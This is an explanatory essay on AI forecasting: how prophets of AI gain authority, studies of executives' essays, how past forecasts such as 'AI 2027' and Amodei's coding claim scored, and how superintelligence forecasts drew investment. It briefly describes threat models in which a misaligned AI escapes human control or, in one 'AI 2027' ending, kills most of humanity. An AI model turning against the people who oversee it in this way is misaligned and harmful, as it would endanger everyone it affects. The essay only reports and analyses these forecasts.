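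Coxon's job gave him good grounds for describing what his colleagues believed and how quickly models were improving, but much weaker grounds for estimating the chance of extinction, which depends on governments, rival companies and systems that nobody has built. The writer Denise Hearn complained that Hubinger's figure seemed to come from nowhere, and Gilman agreed. In fairness, "above ten per cent" is a very loose estimate, which fits Brown and Michael's observation that people who produce knowledge tend to be less certain of it than people who use it.

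An AI developer who resigns has a further advantage in credibility over one who stays. Company heads who forecast great things or great dangers are also describing their own product. Hinton and Coxon gave up jobs in the industry to criticise it, which makes a commercial motive harder to believe.

### Fame from another field

Elon Musk owns an AI company, but many listeners trust his forecasts because of what he has done with cars and rockets. In *Technofuturism is an Apocalyptic Religion That Wants to Kill Us All* (2026), the essayist Sam Kahn recalls hearing Musk predict that "Money won't matter in 2036" and taking it seriously, because Musk was the world's richest man, had access to the leading laboratories, and so presumably knew something. Kahn later noticed that he had no independent reason to expect the end of money, and he came to hear the line as a religious vision.

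Kahn is one reader, looking back after he had changed his mind. But his account is unusual because it shows someone granting authority, while most of the research examines only how speakers seek it. Business success is some evidence of good judgement, and Musk's access was real, but neither is evidence about money in 2036.

Yuval Noah Harari, a widely read historian, is more clearly an outsider. Vassilis Galanos calls such people "prestigious commentators". Harari's training is relevant to how societies absorb new technologies, but not to one of his main warnings, that AI could escape human control.

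AI forecasters get some of their authority from other people. Lagerkvist, Scheuer and Coeckelbergh (2026) note in *Prophetic memory* that journalists, companies and politicians often appoint them to the role. In a 2022 interview, the investor Reid Hoffman asked Sam Altman how people should "look forward" to the business opportunities in very large models. Almost any answer to such a question is a prediction, and Altman replied that someone was about to challenge Google seriously in search.

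### Altman's and Amodei's essays

In September 2024 Altman published "The Intelligence Age", an essay of about a thousand words, on his personal website. The following month Dario Amodei published "Machines of Loving Grace", which is about ten times as long. Neither announced a product. Barkett (2026), in *The Compulsory Imaginary*, compared the two by close reading, looking at how each author built the argument, handled risk and presented his own role. He found four moves that the essays share:

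- Self-exemption. The author distances himself from hype and then makes sweeping forecasts. Amodei says he dislikes AI leaders who talk "like a prophet leading their people to salvation", then describes a future in which AI helps to defeat most diseases and double the human lifespan. Altman's version is a single sentence admitting that the story will not be "entirely positive".
- Naturalising progress. The author makes AGI look like the next stage of history and plays down the decisions behind it. Altman moves from the Stone Age through the agricultural and industrial ages to a path "paved with compute, energy, and human will". He sums up decades of disputed research and investment in the words "deep learning worked".
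- Qualified acknowledgement. The author admits a risk and then shows why it needn't spoil the picture. Altman raises the loss of jobs, says he has "no fear that we'll run out of things to do", and points out that nobody today wishes to be a lamplighter.
- Implicit indispensability. The author describes a future that only companies like his can deliver, without presenting his company as a business. Neither essay discusses competitors, revenue or investors, and both use a "we" that shifts between humanity and the firm. By Barkett's count, Amodei names Anthropic only twice.

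Barkett argues that Amodei's opening differs from a careful writer's ordinary hedging because it doesn't narrow the claims that follow. He accepts that the essays may also be sensible signals to investors and regulators. Two rivals with different reputations made the same moves, so he concludes that leading an AI company pushes them towards this kind of writing.

The evidence for that conclusion is thin. The two men work in the same industry, share much of its culture and wrote within weeks of each other. Barkett acknowledges that imitation and common market pressures may explain part of the resemblance, and that he has no comparable company to test the idea on. An essay on AGI by someone who doesn't run a company would have been a useful comparison.

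The charge of presenting the future as inevitable also fits Altman better than Amodei. Barkett quotes Amodei's claim that democracy and the rule of law are "where humanity was already headed", but the same sentence opens with "If not inevitably, then at least as a statistical tendency". Amodei also lists five limits on what intelligence can achieve, such as the speed of physical experiments. Barkett thinks the list mostly makes the forecasts look carefully derived, but a reader could equally take it as the reasoning that produced them.

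### Scoring what executives write

A larger study, *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine* (Pérez-Urbina, 2025), reached a different conclusion about Amodei's essay. Pérez-Urbina looked for excessive trust in technology's power to solve social problems, which he calls the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine. He identified 19 leading AI executives and investors, collected 32 of their essays, opinion pieces and book chapters, and chose two by each of the seven who had written the most. The 14 texts date from 2017 to 2025.

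Pérez-Urbina labelled passages in each text, for example as promising a utopian future, admitting a risk or proposing a technical fix. He gave the more central ideas double weight and counted them per thousand words. Where P is the total for statements that support the doctrine and C the total for those that go against it, each text receives two scores:

adherence = P − C

balance = min(P, C) / (P + C)

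Adherence measures which way a text leans, and balance runs from 0 (completely one-sided) to 0.5 (evenly split). Altman's "The Intelligence Age" scored 55.15 on adherence, compared with an average of 13.37. Its balance was 0.09, or roughly 61 weighted points in favour for every 6 against. Another text he wrote the same year scored only 9.51 on adherence. Pérez-Urbina warns that a gap like this may reflect the occasion and audience more than a change of mind.

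Pérez-Urbina reads Amodei's essay "Machines of Loving Grace" as a tempered argument, which he calls benign techno-optimism, because it proposes remedies that aren't technical and rejects some of techno-optimism's claims. Barkett suspects that the essay's caution is a way of gaining credibility. Pérez-Urbina doesn't rule this out, and says that benign optimism might be a subtler way for the industry to keep control of its own oversight. The essay's text alone probably can't settle which reading is right.

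The two scholars do agree on how executives handle risk. In 13 of the 14 texts, the author admitted a risk and then moved on to managing, justifying or resolving it. The exception was the "Techno-Optimist Manifesto", in which the investor Marc Andreessen admitted no risks. Ten texts also combined a near-utopian future with the idea that technology drives progress.

However, the coding scheme makes some of this hard to avoid, because it counts a technical remedy for a risk as support for the doctrine and gives it double weight. An executive who said that misaligned AI was dangerous and that researchers must find a way to align it would gain points for techno-supremacy, although many people outside the companies would say the same. Pérez-Urbina chose the weights himself and describes the scores as rough guides. He left out talks and social media posts, so Musk does not appear, having published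 no text long enough to qualify.

### Certainty and urgency

Garibay-Petersen, Lorimer and Menzat (2025), in *Creating certainty where there is none*, looked beyond executives and read 31 English-language texts, most from the year after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Thirteen were by enthusiasts, ten by people they call catastrophists and five by critics of both camps. The other three presented several views. The researchers identified recurring themes and compared the claims in the texts with technical research.

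The researchers found four themes. The writers they studied compared human and machine intelligence and spoke of "humanity" as if AI affected everyone alike. They described AI as an agent that might escape control, which drew attention away from the people building it. They treated particular economic arrangements, such as free competition, as obviously desirable. They also presented change as fast and action as urgent.

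The last theme matters most for authority, because if the future is certain and close, the people who claim to know it deserve a hearing and there seems to be no time for slow democratic debate. Garibay-Petersen and colleagues argue that the industry's urgent appeals also suggest that the companies themselves should respond, perhaps with cooperative officials. They count warnings among these appeals. Yudkowsky's statement that "We are not ready" closes off discussion about the pace of AI in much the same way as Andreessen's call to build as fast as possible.

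But the prophets aren't alone in calling for urgent action. The researcher Timnit Gebru and her colleagues, who rejected the talk of "powerful digital minds", also wrote that it was time to act, in their case against exploitation by AI companies. Part of the technical case against the forecasters is also out of date. Garibay-Petersen and colleagues argued that forecasters had overstated the speed of progress, citing the failures of GPT-4, a 2023 OpenAI model, at arithmetic and unfamiliar programming problems. Later models have largely overcome these failures. The forecasters were more certain than the evidence in 2023 justified, but they were more accurate about the pace of improvement than this criticism suggested.

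### Patterns from the Bible

Lagerkvist and colleagues, who work in media studies, biblical scholarship and philosophy, think that AI leaders draw on what they call "prophetic memory", a stock of patterns inherited from Jewish and Christian scripture that speakers use and audiences recognise without realising it. They gathered posts, books, interviews and press coverage, starting with the people most visible in the international press in 2023, and searched for AI together with terms such as "apocalypse" and "end times". They then read the material as biblical scholars read scripture.

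One study found that AI leaders, like the biblical prophets, speak in times of crisis and offer both doom and salvation. In 2022 Altman wrote that people could cure all diseases and colonise space, and in 2023 he signed a statement on the risk of extinction from AI. Speakers on AI constantly say what "we will see", and two of the Hebrew words for a prophet mean "seer". Harari warns that AI might turn the universe into "a realm of utter darkness", much like Jeremiah, who looked to the heavens "and they had no light". Harari also says he is no prophet, as Amos did before he went on prophesying.

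These parallels are vivid, but the method makes them easy to find, because a search for AI and the apocalypse will turn up apocalyptic talk about AI. If claiming to be a prophet and denying it both count as prophetic, nothing speakers say about whether they are prophets could count against the theory. Lagerkvist and colleagues admit that "we'll see" is a commonplace phrase and say that the difference lies in who is speaking. If so, the words of Altman or Harari may carry authority mostly because of the speaker's standing, and the biblical form may add little.

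Thelot (2026), in *The AI Apocalypse*, divides the pattern into six stages: a flawed world, a prophecy, a time of trials, a threat to humanity's survival, a rescue and a utopia. In the AI version, human bodies and minds are the flaw, lost jobs are the trials, misaligned superintelligence is the threat, and the researcher who solves alignment is the rescuer. Thelot concludes that the warnings matter less for policy than as an expression of ancient anxieties.

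That conclusion doesn't follow, as one of Thelot's own examples shows. To illustrate a secular rescue, Thelot imagines scientists working out at the last second how to divert an asteroid. Asteroids do hit the Earth, and a sound warning about one would go through the same stages. The pattern may help explain why a story grips people, but it isn't evidence for or against the danger being real.

### Forecasters who mean what they say

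The forecasters in these studies may simply be reporting what they believe, on evidence they find convincing. The scholars allow for this. Barkett says that Amodei's self-exemption is not evidence of bad faith. He also says he isn't arguing that either man is wrong about AGI. Pérez-Urbina says that public texts show the positions people construct, which may differ from their private beliefs.

Some testimony supports the reply. When Coxon resigned, people suspected a publicity stunt, which *Yes They Want to Kill Us* (Solnit, 2026) takes as a sign of how little the public trusts the industry. Coxon had already denied it. He said that executives and senior researchers tone down their language in the press to sound sensible, but that he had heard the same people express fear in private. If he is right, close readers of their public essays may underestimate how afraid they are. He is one witness,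 but he was speaking against his former employers, and two people still at Anthropic supported him.

Whether a forecaster is sincere or calculating doesn't settle whether the forecast is accurate. Close reading can't help much either, because somebody with excellent evidence that AI will bring great benefits and great dangers would also write about both, say that time was short and explain why their own work mattered. A better test is whether outsiders can check the forecaster's reasons. They can check the prices and speeds of Kurzweil's 49 machines and argue with Amodei's five limits, but they can do little with a probability of extinction given without reasons.

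A text's skilful writing also does not show that anyone believed it. Barkett and Pérez-Urbina both say that finding out whether readers believed a text would take different research, such as surveys or experiments with readers.

Lagerkvist and colleagues end with the Hebrew Bible's tests for telling a false prophet from a true one, one of which is that the false prophet's predictions fail. Investors and legislators can't wait until 2029 or 2045 to apply that test, but they can check how forecasts whose dates have already passed turned out.

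## How accurate the forecasts were, and what errors cost

Outsiders can score a forecast if it gives a date and a checkable event, and if someone other than the forecaster decides whether the event happened. Many famous AI forecasts fail at least one of these conditions. John McCarthy, who founded Stanford's AI project in 1963, told a reporter that an intelligent machine might take from four to four hundred years, a range too long for anyone who heard him to check. "Human-level AI by 2029" has a date but no agreed definition. An outside judge matters because forecasters who score themselves can choose the interpretation that suits them.

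When a forecast is a probability, a common method is the Brier score, which the American meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed for weather forecasts in 1950:

score = (p − o)²

Here p is the probability, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect score is 0, the worst is 1, and somebody who always says 50% gets 0.25. We can learn little from one score, because a forecaster who gives events a 75% chance should be wrong a quarter of the time. The method works best with many forecasts about many events, but most AI prophets have made only a handful of forecasts about a single event.

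### The early forecasts and Kurzweil's

Early AI forecasts were inaccurate, though not quite as inaccurate as their reputation suggests. For *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*, Muehlhauser (2016) read the best-known quotations in their original context. He was working for the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-maker looking into risks from advanced AI, and wanted to know whether past hype was a reason to discount current forecasts.

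Some early forecasts were wrong however they are interpreted. In 1959 the British mathematician I. J. Good guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years, multiplied or divided by one and a half, or between 1972 and 1989. In 1962 he predicted an "explosion" in science in 1978, when machines would design better machines. By 1970 he expected an "ultraintelligent" machine around 1994, give or take ten years, so the predicted wait had grown from 16 years to 24.

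Other quotations are less reliable. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Marvin Minsky, a founder of the field, as saying that a machine with the general intelligence of an average human was three to eight years off. Minsky denied having said it, and the article had other errors, such as calling Alan Turing "Ronald". But Minsky had made an overoptimistic forecast in 1967, when he wrote that the problem of artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved" within a generation. Herbert Simon's prediction that within twenty years machines would be capable of any work a man can do comes from a passage about which jobs people would still do best, and Muehlhauser thinks it is unclear whether Simon meant human-level AI. A judge would probably still mark the forecast wrong, because the machines of 1980 were nowhere near that capable.

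The most outspoken forecasters were also not typical. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists in or near the field, 27% expected computers with adult human intelligence within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years and 42% in more than 50. The first group was wrong. The second group's forecast period ended in 2022, the year OpenAI released ChatGPT, and how far off they were depends on what counts as adult human intelligence.

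Lists of failed predictions tend to omit these details. The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026), an anonymous website, counts the *Life* quotation against Minsky without mentioning that he denied it. It also records only forecasts that failed or are still open, so it can't show how often forecasters are right. It is still useful for finding dated claims by people who remain influential. In 2001, for example, Eliezer Yudkowsky guessed that an AI able to improve itself would take off between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010.

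Ray Kurzweil's record is hard to score because his forecasts often bundle several claims. In 1999 he wrote that by 2019 a $1,000 computer would roughly match the computing ability of the human brain, and that computers would routinely pass the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in written conversation. Whether the first claim came true depends on an estimate of the brain's capacity, on which experts disagree. The second is easier to check. The archive's compilers correctly mark it wrong, since no system was routinely passing in 2019. But fluent chatbots spread from late 2022, so a generous judge could say this twenty-year forecast was about three years late, compared with about thirty years for Simon and Newell's chess forecast.

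Hans Moravec similarly forecast in 1988 that exponential growth in computing would produce computers with humanlike abilities by around 2010. The archive's compilers note that the hardware trend held but the abilities didn't arrive. This supports the objection that Kurzweil's curves show little about software. Kurzweil's main date, 2029, is still three years away.

### Ninety per cent of the code

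In March 2025 Dario Amodei told an audience at the Council on Foreign Relations that in three to six months the world would be "where AI is writing 90 percent of the code", and that in twelve months AI might be writing essentially all of it. The deadline was September 2025 for the first forecast and March 2026 for the second, more tentative one. He did not specify whose code he meant. He said programmers would still have to decide what a program should do, settle its overall design and judge whether it was secure.

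The forecast that AI would write 90% of code failed for the industry as a whole. After six months The Information, a technology news site, asked Anthropic's own chatbot, Claude, to grade it. Claude gave it an F and estimated that AI was writing about 40% of all code and 20% to 25% of the code in actual products. A chatbot's reading of industry surveys is weak evidence, but its estimate for all code was less than half the forecast share.

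Amodei's forecast did much better as a claim about Anthropic alone. *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, adopted this charitable reading seven months after the speech and still expressed doubt that the forecast had come true. In January 2026 Boris Cherny, the head of Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code, wrote that AI now wrote all of his own code and "pretty much 100%" of the company's (Fortune, 2026). The technology blogger John Gruber had saved the date of the forecast expecting to laugh at it, but when he returned to it after twelve months in Daring Fireball's *Claim Chowder* (2026), he decided that Amodei had been wrong only in putting it too simply.

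Tech Newsday's *Anthropic says AI now writes over 90% of the code behind Claude* is one of several reports of the company's own claim. The firmest figure comes from a securities filing, where misstatements carry legal penalties. It put Claude's share of Anthropic's code contributions in September 2026 at over 90%, according to Infobae's "Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September..." (October 2026). If Cherny was right, Amodei missed his first deadline by about four months, and if only the filing counts, by up to a year. Either way, his forecast was much closer than most people who dismissed it would have guessed.

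But Amodei was also forecasting how his own employees would use his own product. He knew the technology well and had considerable control over how quickly Anthropic's engineers adopted it, so on a charitable reading the forecast was partly a plan. It therefore deserves less credit than a forecast about companies he doesn't run.

### "AI 2027" and its revisions

Few AI forecasts have been scored as much as *AI 2027*, a scenario by the non-profit AI Futures Project. The group's founder, Daniel Kokotajlo, was already taken seriously because of a 2021 blog post, "What 2026 Looks Like". OpenAI hired him a year after the post, and he has since left. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, the blogger Scott Alexander says a reader who missed the post's date could mistake it for a slightly garbled history of the following four years. Alexander co-wrote *AI 2027*, so he is not a neutral judge.

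*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes AI companies automating all of their coding and then reaching superintelligence, all in 2027. In one of its two endings, developers slow down and keep control. In the other, they race on, and an AI kills most of humanity with biological weapons. Eli Lifland, a co-author, said on episode 50 of the podcast AXRP (2026) that the team chose what seemed most likely at each big step and then had to fill in details that were individually unlikely. He gave the particular goals the AI has in the story perhaps a 10% or 20% chance.

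The title has confused many readers. The year 2027 was the authors' mode, the single most likely year, and their medians, the dates by which they thought AGI had an even chance of existing, were later. The two differ because AGI could arrive decades late but only a few years early. In AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, the authors complain that the Guardian and other newspapers compared the old mode with a new median and so exaggerated how far they had retreated. The complaint is fair, but a title with a year in it invites the mistake, and the authors added a clarification to the front page only in November 2025, more than seven months after publication. Their post also gives their earlier medians for AGI:

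| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| 2022 | 2029, then 2027 | 2050 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025, when "AI 2027" appeared | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | End of 2030 | Start of 2035 |

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared their own scenario's numbers for 2025 with what happened and estimated that progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. In July 2026 they raised this to about 75% based on newer data. The scenario predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs, would rise from 72% to 85% by the middle of 2025, but the best actual score was 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. Lifland and Kokotajlo also admit that a graph they had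 shared contained an error.

The authors graded their own predictions, which is normally a reason for distrust, but they published every prediction with its outcome in a spreadsheet so that others can check the calculation. They also averaged over categories, which gave them a lower score than the 75% they would have received by averaging over individual predictions.

By then they had lengthened their forecasts. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full automation of coding three to five years later than the model behind "AI 2027". In April 2026, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that Kokotajlo's median for automated coding had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, because coding agents were improving faster than they had expected. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) shortened the forecasts only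 slightly further.

In November they moved much further. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" some time in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. They use the term for AI good enough that a company would rather have only AI researchers than the best human team without AI. In August even Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had put the chance of this happening before 2029 at only 50%. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AIs will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028.

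Their main evidence was an investigation of Anthropic by METR, an independent evaluator. METR estimated that since October 2025 Anthropic's models had been improving 1.9 times as fast as before on a combined set of benchmarks, and guessed that AI was now responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. Since 80% of the extra 0.9 is roughly 0.7, AI's help alone would be making progress about 1.7 times as fast. That is five months ahead of the "AI 2027" scenario. The forecasters' own August model had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November at less than 4%.

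The new forecast therefore depends heavily on one report. According to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news article on the findings, METR's estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9, depending on how hard the benchmark questions are assumed to be. METR labelled the 80% figure a guess, and it removed from the public version the evidence that growth in computing power couldn't explain the acceleration. Progress has very probably sped up, but it is less certain how much of the speedup is due to AI, and the forecast for 2027 depends on that.

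At least one senior official read the original scenario. Kokotajlo was the guest on the New York Times podcast *Interesting Times* in May 2025 (Douthat 2025, *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse*). The next guest, US vice president JD Vance, said, "I actually read the paper of the guy that you had on" (Douthat 2025, *JD Vance on His Faith and Trump's Most Controversial Policies*). There is very little evidence that it changed his mind, and he doesn't seem to have accepted its timetable. In the same interview, he expected AI to change work fairly slowly and to make truck drivers more productive. Asked whether the government could pause AI if it seemed to be getting out of control, he said he didn't know, because China might not pause too.

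### What the sceptics forecast

Sceptics seldom receive the same scrutiny, partly because they rarely attach a date to "this won't happen soon". *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (Williams, 2026) describes an exception, a 2022 tournament in which superforecasters, people with a proven record of predicting world events, gave AI a 2.3% chance of a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. AI achieved that score in July 2025, which gave the superforecasters a Brier score of 0.95 on the question, almost the worst possible.

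AI has since moved beyond school mathematics competitions. In 2026 it solved one of the Millennium Prize problems, a set of famous questions that each carry a million-dollar award, and a computer has checked the proof. In November a mathematician at Anthropic, working with Claude, proved a second, the Riemann hypothesis. Simon and Newell's forecast of an important new theorem has come true nearly sixty years late.

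Dan Williams, the philosopher who wrote the essay, is sceptical that superintelligence will arrive within a few years and quickly transform the world. But he thinks some sceptical claims are no longer worth taking seriously, such as that AI is fancy autocomplete or that deep learning is about to stop improving. He thinks the best remaining sceptical arguments are about speed and scale. AI's mathematical proofs don't refute those arguments, because they don't show how fast factories or hospitals will change. He also says that Kokotajlo's 2021 forecast has held up surprisingly well, which is stronger testimony from him than from Alexander.

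One tournament question isn't enough to show that optimists forecast better in general, and other evidence is mixed. In a survey on AI progress in 2025, forecasters expected the top score on SWE-bench Verified to reach 88% by the end of the year, and it reached 81%. But they underestimated the combined revenue of the leading AI companies by about half. Epoch AI, a research group that analysed the survey, found that people who expected human-level AI before 2030 also tended to forecast higher benchmark scores. Its analyst points out that the two views needn't go together, since a person can expect rapid gains on benchmarks while doubting that benchmarks measure progress towards human-level AI.

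Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* made a more careful sceptical case, predicting that events would clearly falsify Anthropic's forecast by the middle of 2027. It also predicted that AI might roughly double the speed of research engineering inside the leading companies by early 2027. If METR's guess is right, this was probably too cautious, because making overall progress 1.7 times as fast takes a much larger gain in engineers' speed. Even then, Anthropic would not necessarily be right about AGI.

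### Why waiting can't score a forecast of extinction

*Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?* (Wennerberg, 2026) quotes Anthropic's Evan Hubinger, who put the chance of AI killing everyone at more than 10% "within the next decade". If the true chance is about 10%, there is about a 90% chance that humanity survives the decade and he looks like an alarmist, and if AI does kill everyone, nobody will be left to credit him.

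The Brier score, where lower is better, shows the problem. Suppose the true chance of human extinction is 10%, Hubinger says 10%, and a sceptic says 0.1%. If humanity survives, Hubinger scores 0.01 and the sceptic scores almost exactly 0. Hubinger's expected score is better, at 0.090 against 0.100, but only because of the one-in-ten case in which humanity dies out. No one would be left to compare the scores in that case, so anyone who can compare them will find the sceptic ahead.

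Survival is only weak evidence. An observer who began by thinking the two equally likely to be right should, after ten safe years, still give Hubinger about a 47% chance of being right. Shorter forecasts of more visible harms are easier to test. In November 2026 the safety researcher Buck Shlegeris gave a "maybe 20%" chance that misaligned AI would stop people from living normally within a year, including through major wars and other damage that many people would survive. Judges could check that forecast in November 2027, though he thought a year without such harm was the most likely outcome.

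The other option is to check the predicted steps toward a disaster, as the grading of "AI 2027" does for coding scores and revenue. This can show whether AI is becoming powerful at the expected rate, but it can't test the claim that a powerful AI would turn against people.

A warning can also look mistaken because people heeded it. Lifland and colleagues make their 2027 forecast on the condition that nobody substantially slows down, and in the same post they call for companies to pause. If the companies did pause and no superhuman researcher appeared, the forecast would be void rather than wrong. A partial slowdown would make the forecast harder to judge, because nobody could say how much of the delay the slowdown had caused. Stating the condition is still good practice, because it commits the forecasters in advance to when they would have to admit an error.

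### What being wrong has cost

Forecasting errors have sometimes led to lost funding. In 1966 an American advisory committee reported that no machine could translate general scientific text and that none was in immediate prospect, and the government cancelled its funding for machine translation. The case is well suited to scoring forecasts because outsiders judged the technology and the funder acted on their findings. The cuts to ARPA's AI funding in the 1970s had several causes besides broken promises. Muehlhauser found a longer-lasting effect within the field, where after about 1973 few experts would discuss human-level AI as a medium-term prospect. When funding returned in the 1980s, some older researchers warned younger ones against overclaiming.

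Comparable penalties are hard to find today. Yudkowsky's dates of 2008 or 2010 passed without incident, and his influence grew afterwards. Geoffrey Hinton's 2016 claim about radiologists failed, and legislators still listen to him. Newspapers treated the AI Futures Project's longer dates in January 2026 as a climbdown, yet the Chinese press covered its November update within two days. These cases don't prove that the errors did no harm, since nobody knows how much more influence these people would have had with a better record.

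Several differences from the 1970s probably matter. In that decade, a few officials controlled most of the money and had read the proposals. Investors now can look at revenue, which may reassure them even when a forecast slips. The recent errors are also much smaller. Amodei missed by months and "AI 2027" missed by a quarter to a third of the predicted pace, whereas Simon and Newell missed by decades. People also feel cheated when a promise they funded fails, but are mostly relieved when a warning proves wrong.

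The public may be judging these forecasters by their tone rather than their accuracy. Alex Wennerberg argues that many people dismiss the warnings because safety researchers publish careful charts, while someone who really believed there was a 10% to 50% chance of extinction next year would be beside themselves. He is guessing at other people's reasons, but he describes an audience laughing at a question about existential risk at a book talk in 2026, when the forecasters' record was better than it had ever been.

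Mistaken pessimism can also do harm. In 1969 Minsky and the mathematician Seymour Papert proved that simple neural networks had serious limits, and funding for neural network research soon dwindled to almost nothing. Their proofs were correct but applied only to simple networks. Today's leading AI models are larger, more complex neural networks.

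## How forecasts of superintelligence drew private investment

Private investors pay for most of the work on today's leading AI models. Unlike the officials at ARPA, they can profit from a forecast before it comes true by selling their stake to someone who believes it more. A forecast of superintelligence can therefore attract money even from people who doubt it. Emails, court testimony and biographies show to what extent this happened at some of the largest AI companies.

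### Why a date moves money

An investor values a payment that lies years away at less than the same payment today, because money in hand can earn a return in the meantime. The usual way to compare the two is to discount the future payment:

present value = p × V / (1 + r)^t

Here V is the payoff, p is the chance of receiving it, r is the yearly return the investor demands, and t is the number of years until it arrives.

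Suppose an investor sees a 5% chance that AGI will bring a payoff of $10 trillion, and requires a 15% annual return. If the payoff is 20 years away, that chance is worth about $31 billion today. If it is 5 years away, the chance is worth about $249 billion, or about eight times as much. To raise the value by the same amount without changing the date, a forecaster would have to convince the investor that the chance was about 41%.

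The date matters most to impatient investors. For an investor who requires a return of only 5% a year, the same change of date would only about double the value. Venture capitalists, who buy stakes in young companies, demand high returns and usually have to repay their own backers within about ten years, so a payoff 20 years off is worth very little to them.

A warning needn't put investors off either, because anyone who says that AI may kill everyone within a decade is also saying that it will be extremely powerful by then. Adding a 10% chance of extinction lowers the expected payoff by about a tenth, which is small next to an eightfold rise.

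The calculation depends on the 5%, which nobody can check. An investor could assume 0.5% with equally good reason, and the estimated value would be a tenth as large. Even if the payoff comes, competitors or customers may end up with most of it.

### From Kurzweil's book to Google's purchase

Shane Legg, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, was a software engineer when he read Ray Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999). He came away thinking there was a 50% chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2028. Legg told TIME in 2023 that he took his forecast seriously enough to go back to university. He began a doctorate in 2003, wrote a thesis called "Machine Super Intelligence", and met Demis Hassabis in London in 2009. In 2010 they founded DeepMind with Mustafa Suleyman to build artificial general intelligence.

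Legg was recalling events from more than twenty years earlier, and people often oversimplify their reasons for changing careers when they look back. But he had given the 2028 date in public by 2011, and he did leave his job for a doctorate. His account is good evidence that a prophet's book changed the career of one important person.

The founders then raised money from people who already took superintelligence seriously. Millicosm's *Book Review*, which summarises Sebastian Mallaby's 2026 biography of Hassabis, says that Legg took Hassabis to the Singularity Summit, a conference for believers, and introduced him to Eliezer Yudkowsky. JPT's *DeepMind and Google* describes a nervous Hassabis giving a talk by San Francisco Bay in August 2010 on approaches to building AGI. Both *Book Review* and *Ego, fear and money* (Metz, Weise and colleagues, 2023), a New York Times account based on more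 than 80 interviews, say that Yudkowsky introduced the founders to the investor Peter Thiel. Thiel and his firm invested £1.4 million, about $2.25 million, and became DeepMind's first major investors.

Yudkowsky helped DeepMind's founders reach Thiel, but there is little sign that his forecasts or Legg's persuaded Thiel to invest. Hassabis told Metz and colleagues that he had prepared for the meeting for a year and planned to win Thiel over by talking about chess. LessWrong's *Book review*, another summary of Mallaby, says that Thiel was comfortable investing partly because the idea was contrarian, and that he stopped investing by late 2012 because DeepMind had become too expensive and too mainstream. Legg's forecast date of 2028 can't have made the investment attractive by itself. It was 18 years away in 2010, and at a discount rate of 15% a year, a dollar due then was worth about eight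 cents. To profit, Thiel only needed a later buyer to value the company more highly than he had.

The vision seems to have put other investors off. Hassabis told Stanford University's president, Jonathan Levin, that in 2010 he pitched a plan to solve intelligence and then use it to solve everything else, and that people were "quite confused" (McDowell, 2026).

Hassabis met Elon Musk about two years later at a conference run by Thiel's fund, and they had lunch at SpaceX. Musk explained that he wanted to settle Mars as a refuge from dangers on Earth. Hassabis replied that this would work as long as superintelligent machines didn't follow people there. According to Metz and colleagues, Musk had not thought of that danger, and he soon invested in DeepMind to be closer to the technology.

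When Google bought DeepMind for $650 million in 2014, it had evidence of what the company could do as well as a vision. Google's co-founder Larry Page had seen a DeepMind program teach itself to play Atari games. Musk may have helped bring about the sale by boasting to Page about his stake in DeepMind, as LessWrong's review reports. Large companies were also competing fiercely for researchers. In late 2012 Geoffrey Hinton and two of his students had auctioned themselves, and Google won with a bid of $44 million after Microsoft and the Chinese company Baidu had pushed up the price.

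Shared belief in AI's importance affected which company bought DeepMind. Facebook offered the founders more money, but Mark Zuckerberg would not accept their conditions, a ban on military use and an independent board to oversee AGI. Mallaby adds that Hassabis turned Facebook down because Zuckerberg couldn't see that AI mattered more than virtual reality or 3D printing. Hassabis chose Google mainly for its computing power.

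Mallaby says that Hassabis was never part of the "Singularity crowd". By August 2026, Hassabis was telling people they were "standing in the foothills of the singularity", according to Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026).

### Musk, Altman and the founding of OpenAI

In April 2026, Musk testified before a jury in his lawsuit accusing OpenAI, which he had co-founded, of abandoning its purpose as a charity. According to Aaj News' *Key takeaways from Musk's testimony at OpenAI trial*, he said he had once asked Page what would happen if AI wiped out all humans. Musk testified that Page said this would be fine as long as AI survived, and called him a "speciesist" for caring more about humans. Musk said OpenAI existed because of that insult.

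Emails from the case complicate the story. *OpenAI Email Archives*, a compilation on LessWrong, begins on 25 May 2015 with a message from Sam Altman to Musk. Altman thought humanity could "almost definitely not" be stopped from developing AI, and that if it was going to happen anyway, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. He suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI". Musk replied two hours later that it was probably worth a conversation. By 24 June Altman had proposed a mission, a first team of seven to ten people, a building, and a five-member board that included both men.

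Metz and colleagues date Musk's quarrel with Page to Musk's birthday party that July. If they are right, the insult came after the plan and can't have inspired it, though it may have strengthened Musk's commitment. Walter Isaacson, Musk's biographer, dates the quarrel to 2013, which would make Musk's version possible.

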